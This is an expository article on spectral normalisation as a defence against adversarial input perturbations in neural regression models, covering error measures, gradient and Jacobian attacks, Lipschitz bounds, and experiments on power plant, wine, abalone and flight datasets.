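# Spectral normalisation as a defence against adversarial perturbations in regression models

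## What it means to attack a regression model

Spectral normalisation limits how far a neural network's output can move when its input changes a little. During training, it rescales each weight matrix so that it stretches no vector by more than a chosen factor. It can be used to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that an attacker selects to push the output as far off as possible. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A regression model instead predicts one or more real numbers, such as the arrival time of a flight or the price of a house, and it is less obvious what counts as a successful attack.

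An early paper on these perturbations in deep networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), described small additive changes to an input that produced large changes at a network's last layer. Work on regression came later and is still sparse. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) found few earlier studies, most of which covered special cases such as ensembles of linear models. A review of attacks on tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found that neither the theory nor the evaluation methods had yet been properly extended to regression, although in principle an attacker only has to change the objective function. The review suggests that regression datasets are scarce and that attacks on regression models are rarer in practice.

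### The model and the perturbation

A feedforward network computes its prediction in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and, except at the last layer, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) trained several such networks in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*. The smallest predicts the hourly electrical output of a power plant from four ambient measurements. Its weight matrices are 10×4, 6×10 and 1×6, so the four inputs become ten numbers, then six, then one.

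Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between prediction and true value, averaged over the data. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* that this amounts to assuming the true values follow a Gaussian distribution around the prediction. The objective does not measure how the model behaves between the data points or just beside them.

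An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, so that the network f receives x + δ. The attack must limit δ, because anyone can change a prediction by replacing the input altogether. The usual limit is that the norm of δ, a measure of the vector's size, must not exceed some budget ε. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

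The choice of norm matters a lot when there are many inputs. If an attacker changes each of a model's 100 inputs by 0.1, the perturbation has a maximum norm of 0.1 but a Euclidean norm of 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this gap to explain why even linear models are vulnerable. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs while the maximum norm stays at ε. With 100 weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 5. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 could move it by only 0.5. A budget of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the norm and the scale of the inputs. Experimenters commonly standardise each input to unit variance first, so that a change of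 0.1 to one input is a tenth of its standard deviation.

The attacks described below are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights. This assumption is pessimistic for most deployed systems but sensible for testing a defence.

### Why regression has no natural threshold

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it flips the label; shifting the model's internal scores is not enough. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) write in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that "there is no natural margin in regression tasks." A regression model's output varies continuously, so any nonzero shift in it changes the prediction.

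In regression, someone has to choose how far the output must move for an attack to count as successful. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from electrical brain signals. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the output by at least 0.2. Their attacks succeeded on about 99% of trials or more, while random noise of roughly the same size never did. The gap between deliberate and random perturbations is convincing, but the success rate is harder to interpret. The experimenters chose the 0.2 threshold themselves, and it is about as large as the models' typical error on clean data (between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on the model and the dataset).

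The application sometimes supplies a better threshold, though one that does not transfer to other problems. *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* considers a scenario in which an insurer estimates clients' body mass index from photographs and uses the estimate when setting coverage. An attack there matters if it shifts the estimate enough to change the terms of coverage. Huang, Martin and colleagues, working on astronomical data, proposed measures of attack strength that account for the physical properties of the predictions.

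Nguyen and Raff stress a deeper difference between classification and regression. A classifier should return the same label when an image changes imperceptibly, but a regression model should return a slightly different number when its input changes slightly. For example, it should predict a slightly higher price for a house with slightly more floor area. A model that always predicted the average price would be immune to attack but useless. A defence therefore has to remove excess sensitivity while preserving what the model was built to learn, even though it is unclear exactly how much sensitivity is too much.

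### Clean error, fooling error, attacked error

Without a threshold, researchers report distances. Three of them matter, and they are easy to confuse. Let y be the true value for the original input.

- Clean error is the distance between f(x) and y: how wrong the model is on unperturbed test data.
- Fooling error is the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x): how far the attack moved the output.
- Attacked error is the distance between f(x + δ) and y: how wrong the model is after the attack.

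Gupta and colleagues use "fooling error" in this sense. They call attacked error "mean accuracy error" and shorten it to MAE, which most readers will take for mean absolute error on clean data.

Suppose a model predicts that a flight will land in 64 minutes, but it will actually land in 60, so the clean error is 4 minutes. One perturbation moves the prediction to 70, and another of the same size moves it to 58. Both have a fooling error of 6 minutes, but the attacked error is 10 minutes for the first and 2 for the second. An attack that maximises fooling error without using the true landing time can therefore make the prediction more accurate.

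By the triangle inequality, the attacked error for any single input is at most the sum of the clean error and the fooling error, and at least the difference between them. A competent attacker pushes the prediction away from the truth, which brings the attacked error close to the sum. In one of the tests by Gupta and colleagues, on the ages of abalone, a clean error of 1.68 and a fooling error of 0.36 gave an attacked error of 2.04. Capping the fooling error therefore limits the error an attack can add, but it limits the attacked error only if the clean error also stays small. If a heavily constrained model predicts 75 minutes for the flight above, whatever the attacker does, its fooling error is zero but its attacked error is 15 minutes, which is worse than the undefended model's under either perturbation.

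Classification has similar distinctions. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates definitions based on a changed prediction, which correspond to fooling error, from those that compare the new prediction with the original label, which correspond to attacked error. Another definition compares the new prediction with the correct answer for the perturbed input. This would be the fairest standard, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it is usually impossible to measure because the perturbed points have no labels.

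Experimenters get around this by assuming that the true value stays the same under the perturbation. The assumption is easy to defend for images. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, so a change below that precision carries no information about the scene. The assumption is harder to defend for regression on tables of measurements. If the flight's distance were actually a tenth of a standard deviation greater, the flight would arrive later, and a model that predicted this would be right. Nguyen and Raff concede in a footnote that the assumption is "not absolutely true" and adopt it for simplicity, since they do not know the function that generated the data.

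How much this matters depends on what the perturbation represents. If an attacker falsifies the recorded distance while the aircraft flies its usual route, the true arrival time stays fixed and attacked error is the right measure. If the perturbation represents a real change in the world, both fooling error and attacked error penalise the model for some changes in its prediction that it ought to make.

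### Singular values, the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The defence and one of the main attacks both depend on how far a matrix can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3, and turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of length 3 and 1. These two lengths are the singular values of A. The input directions that produce them, (1, 1) and (1, −1) scaled to unit length, are its right singular vectors.

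The spectral norm of A is its largest singular value, here 3. This is the largest factor by which A can stretch the Euclidean length of any vector. Dividing A by 3 gives a matrix with spectral norm 1, and this kind of division is the core operation in spectral normalisation.

If the model were f(x) = Ax, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 would be about (0.07, 0.07), which would move the output by 0.3. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) would move it by only 0.1. Under a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker could use the longer vector (0.1, 0.1) and move the output by 0.42. The spectral norm gives the exact worst case for Euclidean attacks, but it has to be converted before it applies to attacks measured in other norms.

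Near any given input x, a network with activation functions behaves almost like a single matrix. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at x. The spectral norm of J(x) measures how sensitive the model is at x, and it can vary widely between inputs.

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that, between any two inputs, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. The smallest such number is 3 for the linear model above, and for a network it is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches at any input. Nguyen and Raff point out that if a model has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation of size ε can produce a fooling error above L·ε. With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, no attack can move the output by more than 0.3.

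### Three ways of finding a bad perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input by ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one pass of backpropagation, the routine that also computes gradients in training. It changes every input feature by the full amount the maximum-norm budget allows, which would be optimal if the loss were linear in x. For a regression model with one output and squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of the output, so the attack pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. When the prediction is exactly right, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction, so it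 helps to start from a random point nearby.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker moves a short distance, pulls the perturbation back inside the budget if it has gone outside, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and moves again. Nguyen and Raff used ten steps of 0.025 with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each input, and compared this with a single FGSM step of 0.1, which has the same budget. Repeating the step helps because the network is nonlinear, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide further away.

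Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is plausible, but its evidence comes from image classifiers, and small networks on tabular data may behave differently.

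The Jacobian attack directly uses how much the network stretches changes to its input, instead of using the loss. Balda and colleagues developed a version for both classification and regression, and Gupta and colleagues adapted it to tabular regression. With a Euclidean budget, the attack works as follows.

1. Compute the Jacobian J(x) and replace the network near x by its linear approximation.
2. Assume for the moment that the prediction is close to the truth, so that moving far from f(x) also means moving far from y.
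3. Find the direction that J(x) stretches most. This is its top right singular vector v, and a step of length ε along it moves the linearised output by ε times the spectral norm of J(x).
4. Try both +εv and −εv on the real network and keep whichever lands further from the true value.

The last step matters because the linear approximation can't be used to choose between the two signs, and the flight example showed the effect the wrong sign can have. When the true value is unavailable, the attack uses the model's own output instead. Gupta and colleagues also give closed-form solutions for several other pairs of norms, and a way to attack only some of the inputs, which is useful when a table contains categories, such as the airline, that cannot change by a small amount. They found that refining the result with projected gradient steps improved it only marginally.

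For a model with a single output, the Jacobian is one row, the gradient of that output, and the top singular vector points along it. The attack is then similar to FGSM, but with a Euclidean budget instead of a maximum-norm one. With several outputs, the two attacks can differ more, because FGSM increases the model's existing error, while the Jacobian attack perturbs the input in the direction that most changes the outputs.

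All three methods find particular bad perturbations and may miss worse ones. The fooling error they report is therefore a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound. The exact constant of a deep network is usually infeasible to compute, but it is at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gave bounds of this kind in 2013 and cautioned that a small enough bound rules out damaging perturbations, but a large one does not show that they exist.

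## How normalising each layer limits the change in the output

A defence can use an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant instead of the exact value, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is one such bound. In a plain feedforward network, it equals the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Undefended networks have this bound too, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that after ordinary training it is typically too large to guarantee much. Spectral normalisation keeps the spectral norms small throughout training, so that their product stays at or below a Lipschitz target L that the designer chooses.

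### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. The first layer computes Wx + b for the original input and W(x + δ) + b for the perturbed one. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the bias b and leaves Wδ. The length of Wδ is at most σ(W) times the length of δ, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk et al., 2018) derives the layer's Lipschitz constant this way.

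The ReLU activation function never lengthens the difference between two vectors, because it acts on each entry separately and never widens the gap between two entries. If an entry is positive for both inputs, the gap stays the same. If it is negative for both, the gap disappears, and if the signs differ, the gap shrinks. *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Pan and Mishra, 2021) lists other functions that never lengthen the difference, including leaky ReLU, softplus, tanh and the sigmoid. GELU, which is common in transformers, is a slight exception. Its slope reaches about 1.13, so each GELU layer multiplies the bound by that factor.

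The same argument applies at each later layer, with the difference that leaves one layer becoming the difference that enters the next. For a network with m layers, this gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_m) · ‖δ‖

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If the product of the spectral norms is at most L and the perturbation is no longer than ε, the output moves by at most L·ε. The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker found δ, so the limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

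For a regression model, the limit L·ε on the change in the output is the same for all inputs, and the designer knows it before the model makes any predictions. If an application can tolerate a shift of t in the output, it can tolerate any perturbation up to length t/L. The guarantee covers only the fooling error, so the attacked error can still be as large as the clean error plus L·ε. A classifier's guarantee also depends on the gap between its two highest scores. Brau and colleagues show that the label is safe against Euclidean perturbations up to a radius equal to that gap divided by L√2, so the radius differs from input to input and is small wherever the gap is small.

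### Estimating the spectral norm during training

Enforcing the limit during training requires each matrix's spectral norm, which changes with every update. Singular value decomposition gives the exact value, but Pan and Mishra note that the computation it needs for a p × q matrix grows as p²q or pq², whichever is smaller. Repeating it thousands of times is impractical for large layers.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which takes less computation than calculating it exactly. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Normalising the second network made training more stable, though the paper did not aim to stop attacks. The algorithm stores a randomly initialised vector u for each weight matrix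 W. At every training update, it performs the following steps:

1. Compute v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.
2. Compute u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as σ(W) ≈ uᵀWv.
4. Run the network with W/σ(W) in place of W, compute the gradient of the loss, and update W.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales v to unit length, so the part along the vector with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, the first three rounds from u = (1, 0) give estimates of 2.864, 2.998 and 3.000. One round per update is usually enough, because each update changes W only slightly and the algorithm reuses u from the previous update.

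Normalising each layer adds a modest amount of training time. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, timed 40 passes through the training data with and without a version of this method. It increased the time from 17 to 31 seconds for a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, and from 229 to 283 seconds for a larger convolutional network. The relative increase is largest for small networks, which are common in regression on tabular data, but for them it amounts to seconds.

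A bigger concern for a guarantee is that power iteration underestimates σ(W) until it converges. Gouk and colleagues point out that the estimate is the stretch along one direction, and no direction stretches by more than σ(W). Dividing W by this estimate therefore leaves its norm a little above the limit. Miyato and colleagues monitored their layers during training and found norms mostly between 1 and 1.05, with two layers further off at the beginning. These errors multiply across layers, so an excess of 5% in each of eight layers would raise the product bound by 48%.

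Pan and Mishra are more critical, arguing that a single iteration is inaccurate in most cases and that the method may not converge if two singular values tie for the largest or if the starting vector has no component along the leading singular vector. Miyato and colleagues note that a random starting vector is practically certain to have such a component. A tie leaves the direction undetermined but does not affect the norm, which is all the defence needs, because any combination of the tied directions is stretched by the same amount.

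After training, the designer can correct the remaining error by running the iteration to convergence, or computing the exact decomposition once, and then either reporting the true product or rescaling the layers to meet the target. This takes almost no time for a regression network with a few small matrices. Without this check, L is only the training target, and the network may slightly exceed it.

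### Normalisation, penalty and projection

In the method of Miyato and colleagues, the stored matrix W is free to grow, but the network only ever uses W/σ(W), whose spectral norm is 1. The gradient passes through the division. Doubling W doubles σ(W) and leaves the quotient unchanged, so training can alter the relative sizes of the singular values but not the largest one. This rule also scales weak layers up, because it sets the norm to 1 exactly. Farnia and colleagues used a looser rule that acts only on matrices above a cap β:

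W ← W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

They observed that supervised training was faster this way. Both rules give the same guarantee, because the product bound requires only that no layer exceed its limit.

Yoshida and Miyato had proposed a penalty a year earlier, in 2017. Pan and Mishra write out the resulting training objective as

average prediction loss + (λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)² + … + σ(W_m)²)

A larger λ lowers the norms, but the designer can't know their final values in advance because the penalty competes with the prediction loss. Brau and colleagues similarly note that a related penalty, which pushes all singular values of the weight matrices towards 1, brings the matrices close to that condition without guaranteeing that they reach it. A network trained with a penalty still has a product bound, but the designer has to measure it after training. Pan and Mishra call the penalty "spectral normalization",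 so readers can't tell from that term alone whether a network has a fixed limit.

Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty adds up the squared norms, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the product of the norms. Two layers with norms of 3 and 1/3 have a product of 1 and a sum of squares of 9.11. Two layers with norms of 1.4 have a larger product, 1.96, but a sum of squares of only 3.92, so the penalty is lower for the more sensitive pair. This objection is much weaker for a ReLU network, because dividing one layer's weights and biases by 3 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged. This rescaling turns norms of 3 and 1/3 into norms of 1 and 1, which reduces the sum of squares to 2. The penalty pushes training towards that balanced version, so its lack of a fixed limit is the more serious weakness.

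Projection, the method of Gouk and colleagues, sets a fixed limit on each layer's norm. After each ordinary optimiser step, the program scales any weight matrix whose norm exceeds the cap λ back down to the cap and overwrites the stored weights. The scaling formula is the same one Farnia and colleagues use, but in normalisation the division is part of the network and the gradient takes it into account. Both methods leave every layer within its limit after each update, up to the error in the estimated norm. When Gouk and colleagues fitted networks to a wavy one-dimensional curve, those with a spectral-norm cap behaved differently from those with the same numerical cap on other norms. They suspected that the cause was error in the estimated spectral norm from running too few power iterations.

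Newer methods avoid estimating the spectral norm. Brau and colleagues describe layers that compute their weight matrix from unconstrained parameters in a way that guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. They also describe optimisers that move only among orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. These methods can satisfy the constraint at every step of training. However, an orthogonal matrix has no singular value below 1, so it can't dampen irrelevant directions. Miyato and colleagues criticised an earlier penalty that encouraged orthogonality on these grounds. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm preserves the ratios between its singular values, so the layer can still respond to some directions and ignore others.

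The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists limits on weights as one of five families of methods. The other four act on gradients, activation functions, the margins between classes, or the architecture. The margin methods have no direct counterpart in regression because it has no classes to separate.

### Dividing the target among the layers

If a network has m layers and the designer wants a Lipschitz constant of at most L, each layer can have a spectral norm of up to the m-th root of L. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to a regression model that predicts the aerodynamic forces on a drone close to the ground. It divides every weight matrix, including the last layer's, by its spectral norm and multiplies the result by the m-th root of L. The controller's calculation of the motor speeds is only sure to converge if the network's Lipschitz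 constant is small enough, so the physics of the drone limits how large L can be.

For a whole-network limit of L = 2, the cap on each layer falls from 1.414 with two layers to 1.189 with four and 1.072 with ten. Gouk and colleagues instead choose the cap directly, so the limit for the whole network is the cap raised to the power of the depth. A cap of 1.5 gives a limit of about 5 for four layers and about 58 for ten, so the networks in two papers that report the same cap may have very different limits.

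The proof does not require equal caps, since any set of caps whose product is L gives the same guarantee. In a plain ReLU network, equal caps are no more restrictive than unequal ones, because the designer can shift scale from one layer to another without changing the predictions. With tanh or the sigmoid, which flatten out for large values, how L is divided among the layers can affect what the network can learn.

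A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows how the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Let W₁ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, let W₂ = (1, 1), and omit the constant vectors. The spectral norms are 3 and √2, so the product bound is 3√2 ≈ 4.24. When both hidden units are active, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂, whose gradient (3, 1) has length √10 ≈ 3.16. The gradient is shorter when either unit is inactive, so the true Lipschitz constant is √10. The product bound is higher because it multiplies the largest effects of the two layers, which no single perturbation can produce together. W₁ stretches most along (1, 0), while W₂ responds most to (1, 1).

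If L = 2, each layer may have a norm of at most √2 ≈ 1.414. W₂ already has this norm, but W₁ must be multiplied by 0.471, which changes its entries to 1.414 and 0.471. The gradient becomes (1.414, 0.471), with length 1.49. A perturbation of length 0.1 can now move the output by at most 0.149, down from 0.316 before normalisation and below the guaranteed limit of 0.2.

| Network | Diagonal of W₁ | Product bound | True constant |
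|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| W₁ divided to meet the cap | 1.414, 0.471 | 2 | 1.49 |
| Only the largest singular value of W₁ reduced | 1.414, 1 | 2 | 1.73 |

The last row of the table shows an alternative mentioned by Miyato and colleagues, which lowers the singular values above the cap to the cap and leaves the others unchanged. It meets the same target and keeps more of the model's response to x₂, but it requires a full singular value decomposition. Dividing the whole matrix takes less computation but weakens the response in every direction, including those whose singular values were already within the cap. In both cases the network is less sensitive than the target allows, and this gap can widen in deeper networks.

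The example also shows why a regression model has to be trained with the limit in force. Dividing W₁ only after training would multiply every prediction by 0.471, so a predicted house price of 300,000 would become about 141,000. A classifier without constant vectors would keep all its labels, because scaling all the scores equally doesn't change which one is highest.

### Layers that complicate the bound

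The product bound assumes that the network is a chain of weight matrices and activation functions, and that the activation functions do not expand distances. Networks often contain other parts, some of which can weaken or remove the guarantee.

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across an image or a signal. This operation is linear, so it corresponds to one very large matrix, and the bound depends on that matrix's spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues rearranged the kernel into a much smaller matrix and normalised that instead. They noted that the two norms would differ only by a fixed factor, but the factor can be large, because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap and a single changed pixel enters the output several times. Farnia and colleagues tested this method on an image classifier with two convolutional layers. They set the limit for each layer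 to 1.60, but the true spectral norms were 7.72 and 7.45. The product bound for the two layers was therefore 57.5, so they could stretch a perturbation by up to that factor instead of the intended 2.56.

Both Gouk and colleagues and Farnia and colleagues fix this by running power iteration on the convolution itself. They replace multiplication by W with the convolution, and multiplication by Wᵀ with the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already provide. In the tests by Farnia and colleagues, the corrected method took at most 11% longer than normalising the kernel, and both layers ended at 1.60. Anyone relying on a guarantee for a convolutional regression model, such as one that estimates age from a photograph, should therefore check which version the software uses.

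A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Gouk and colleagues show that the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g. Even if every layer inside g has a spectral norm of 1, the limit for the block is 2, and ten such blocks in a row have a limit of 1,024. Halving the sum x + g(x) brings the limit for each block back to 1. Brau and colleagues describe blocks with a skip connection whose inner part is tied to its own weights so that the whole block never expands distances.

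Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation over the data and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. After training, this is a fixed linear operation whose Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the features. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ is 1, the layer multiplies differences in that feature by 10. Spectral normalisation tends to make the values inside the network smaller, and batch normalisation can cancel this reduction. Gouk and colleagues keep batch normalisation but constrain γ and include the layer's constant in the product of the layers' constants.

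The last layer matters more in regression than in classification. A designer may leave it unnormalised so that the predictions can reach the range the data require. The limit for the whole network is then the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms and the spectral norm of the last matrix, which can grow freely during training. If the hidden layers have norms of 1 and the last layer's norm reaches 30, the limit is 30. A trainable scale factor on a normalised layer, which Miyato and colleagues tried as a variant, has the same effect. The designer can still compute the limit after training, but the network no longer has a Lipschitz target.

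Attention layers, the central component of transformers, weight parts of the input by scores computed from the same input, so the output contains products of the input with itself. As Brau and colleagues explain, the Jacobian of such a layer grows without limit as the input grows, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Capping the weight matrices does not change this. Some researchers have redesigned attention to have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those for convolutional networks. The product bound therefore suits the small feedforward models of tabular regression much better than it suits regression models built on standard transformers.

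### Units and norms

A Lipschitz constant has the units of the output divided by those of the input. If the designer standardises every input and the output to unit variance before training, a constant of 2 means that a perturbation of length 0.1 in the standardised inputs changes the prediction by at most 0.2 standard deviations of the output.

Suppose that flight arrival times in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and remaining distances have one of 50 kilometres. Under the guarantee, falsifying the distance by 5 kilometres, a tenth of a standard deviation, can shift the predicted arrival by at most 4 minutes, or 0.8 minutes per kilometre. An aircraft flying at 750 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in 0.08 minutes. The limit is ten times that, so the model can still represent the real effect of distance. A designer can check any input this way if its effect is roughly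 known. The same model with its output in minutes would have a constant of 40 instead of 2, so values of L from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers scaled their data in the same way.

The choice of norm can change the guarantee even more, because the product bound applies to Euclidean length and many attacks have a maximum-norm budget. A perturbation that can change each of d features by up to ε can have a Euclidean length of up to ε·√d. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.2 for 4 features and 1.96 for 384. For L = 2, the guaranteed limit on the fooling error rises from 0.4 to 3.92 standard deviations of the output. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, 3.92 standard deviations is the width of the range holding the middle 95% of them, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

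To limit the shift to 0.2 standard deviations against the same attack on 384 features, the designer would need L ≈ 0.10. Such a model could in principle still give very different predictions for different rows, because inputs with many features lie further apart. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random rows of a standardised table is √(2d), or about 28 for 384 features, so predictions for two rows that far apart could differ by 2.8 standard deviations. How much accuracy the model would lose depends on whether the output varies along directions in which the rows differ or along directions in which they hardly differ. If the attacker can change only some of the features, the guarantee improves without any change to the model. With 4 of the 384 features open to attack, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most 0.2 again.

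A designer who expects attacks of this kind can avoid the conversion from Euclidean length by capping a different norm. Gouk and colleagues show that, when the maximum norm measures both input and output changes, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of its weight matrix. This sum can be computed exactly in one pass over the weights, without power iteration. The resulting bound on the network isn't always tighter. In the original two-layer example, the row sums give 3 × 2 = 6, the same as the converted Euclidean bound, while the true worst case is 4. For a matrix with n columns, the largest row sum can be up to √n times the spectral norm. In a network with wide hidden layers, this factor can enter at every layer, whereas the conversion from Euclidean length enters only once, at the input.

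## The case for a fixed bound: experiments on regression

Engineers who design safety-critical systems usually set a component's requirements before building it, then show that it meets them. Supporters of a fixed bound want to treat neural networks the same way. Gupta and colleagues, some of whom worked at the aerospace company Thales, write that engineers can specify both a Lipschitz target and a performance target before training starts. In a 2022 follow-up, they explained that the Lipschitz target would come from safety analysts, who work out how far each output may acceptably shift, given the range of the inputs. They describe this as current practice in many industries.

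Suppose that air traffic controllers can tolerate a shift of 2 minutes in a predicted arrival time, and that errors in the standardised inputs have a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. The target Lipschitz constant is then 2/0.1 = 20 minutes per unit of input, or 1 in standardised units if arrival times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If a network meets this target, no attack of length 0.1 or less can shift its prediction by more than 2 minutes, whatever the input.

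According to the follow-up, industrial safety experts generally prefer such proofs to testing a finished network, because testing is always limited. The preference makes sense for a system that a certification authority must approve before it enters service. However, a bound does not make the predictions accurate, so experiments must show whether a normalised network resists attacks better than an ordinary one and still predicts well.

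### Four datasets under attack

Gupta and colleagues trained each of their networks twice with the same architecture, once in the ordinary way and once with a cap on each layer's spectral norm. They then ran the Jacobian attack on both versions with a Euclidean budget. Three of the four datasets are public:

- The power plant data have 9,568 rows, and the network is the small one with 4 inputs introduced earlier.
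- The red wine data have 1,599 rows and 11 inputs, mostly chemical measurements, from which the network predicts a quality score between 0 and 10. It has hidden layers of 100, 100, 100 and 10 units.
- The abalone data have 4,177 rows and 8 inputs. The network estimates the age of each shellfish from its physical measurements, using four hidden layers of 256 units.

The fourth dataset, from Thales, contains about 3.7 million flights, of which 2.2 million were used for training. The network refines an initial estimate of a flight's arrival time using 14 inputs, including speed, distance, departure delay and the coordinates of both airports.

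The table shows the results at the larger of the two perturbation sizes that Gupta and colleagues tried on each dataset, including their relative measure of damage, SMAPE, explained below.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Fooling error, standard | Fooling error, normalised | Reduction | SMAPE, standard | SMAPE, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0077 | 4% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
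| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Abalone | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0240 | 0.0175 | 27% | 1.24 | 0.72 |

Normalisation reduced the fooling error on every dataset. Halving the perturbation roughly halved the error both with and without normalisation, so normalisation reduced the error by a similar proportion at the smaller size. The power plant and flight errors are too small to be in megawatts or minutes, so those outputs were presumably on a different scale. Only comparisons within a row are therefore meaningful.

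The benefit varies a lot, and the size of each network relative to its data may explain part of this. The power plant network has 123 parameters and about 7,650 training rows. The wine network has about 22,400 parameters for fewer than 1,300 rows, and the abalone network has about 200,000 for roughly 3,300 rows. A network with far more parameters than training rows can fit the data in many ways, some with steep slopes that the data do not require. Normalisation can remove those slopes without losing anything useful. The power plant network is much less able to form such slopes, so most of its sensitivity may reflect the real effect of the weather on power output. The flight network fits this pattern only loosely. If it has the ten hidden layers of 30 units described in the follow-up, it has roughly 10,000 parameters for 2.2 million rows, yet its fooling error still fell by 27%. Four datasets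 are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation, especially as the caps may have differed in strictness.

### What the results leave out

Gupta and colleagues do not report the Lipschitz targets they used, so a reader cannot calculate the guaranteed limit on the fooling error, which is the method's main advantage. The published figures show only how far one attack moved the output on average.

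The reported results also omit the normalised networks' clean error and attacked error. However, the standard networks' figures show how much the clean error could rise before normalisation stopped helping. On these datasets, the standard networks' attacked error is almost exactly the sum of clean error and fooling error. A normalised network therefore does better under attack as long as its clean error rises by less than its fooling error falls. For wine, the fooling error fell by 0.18 and the standard clean error was 0.47, so the clean error could rise by up to 38%. The corresponding margins are 29% for abalone, 71% for flights and only about 5% for the power plant, where even a small loss of accuracy would have cancelled the benefit.

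The second measure in the table, the symmetric mean accuracy percentage error (SMAPE), can't fill this gap. Let c be the clean error for one input and a its attacked error. SMAPE is the average of

2(a − c) / (a + c)

over the inputs for which the attack increased the error. It runs from 0, when the attack adds nothing, to 2, when the prediction was exactly right before the attack. Because it compares the added error with the error that was already there, it falls when a model becomes less accurate. In the earlier flight example, the more harmful perturbation raised the error from 4 minutes to 10, which gives a SMAPE of 12/14 ≈ 0.86. If a second model has a clean error of 15 minutes and an attack again adds 6, the SMAPE is 12/36 ≈ 0.33. The second model looks more than twice as robust, although the attack moved it just as far and its predictions are worse both before and after.

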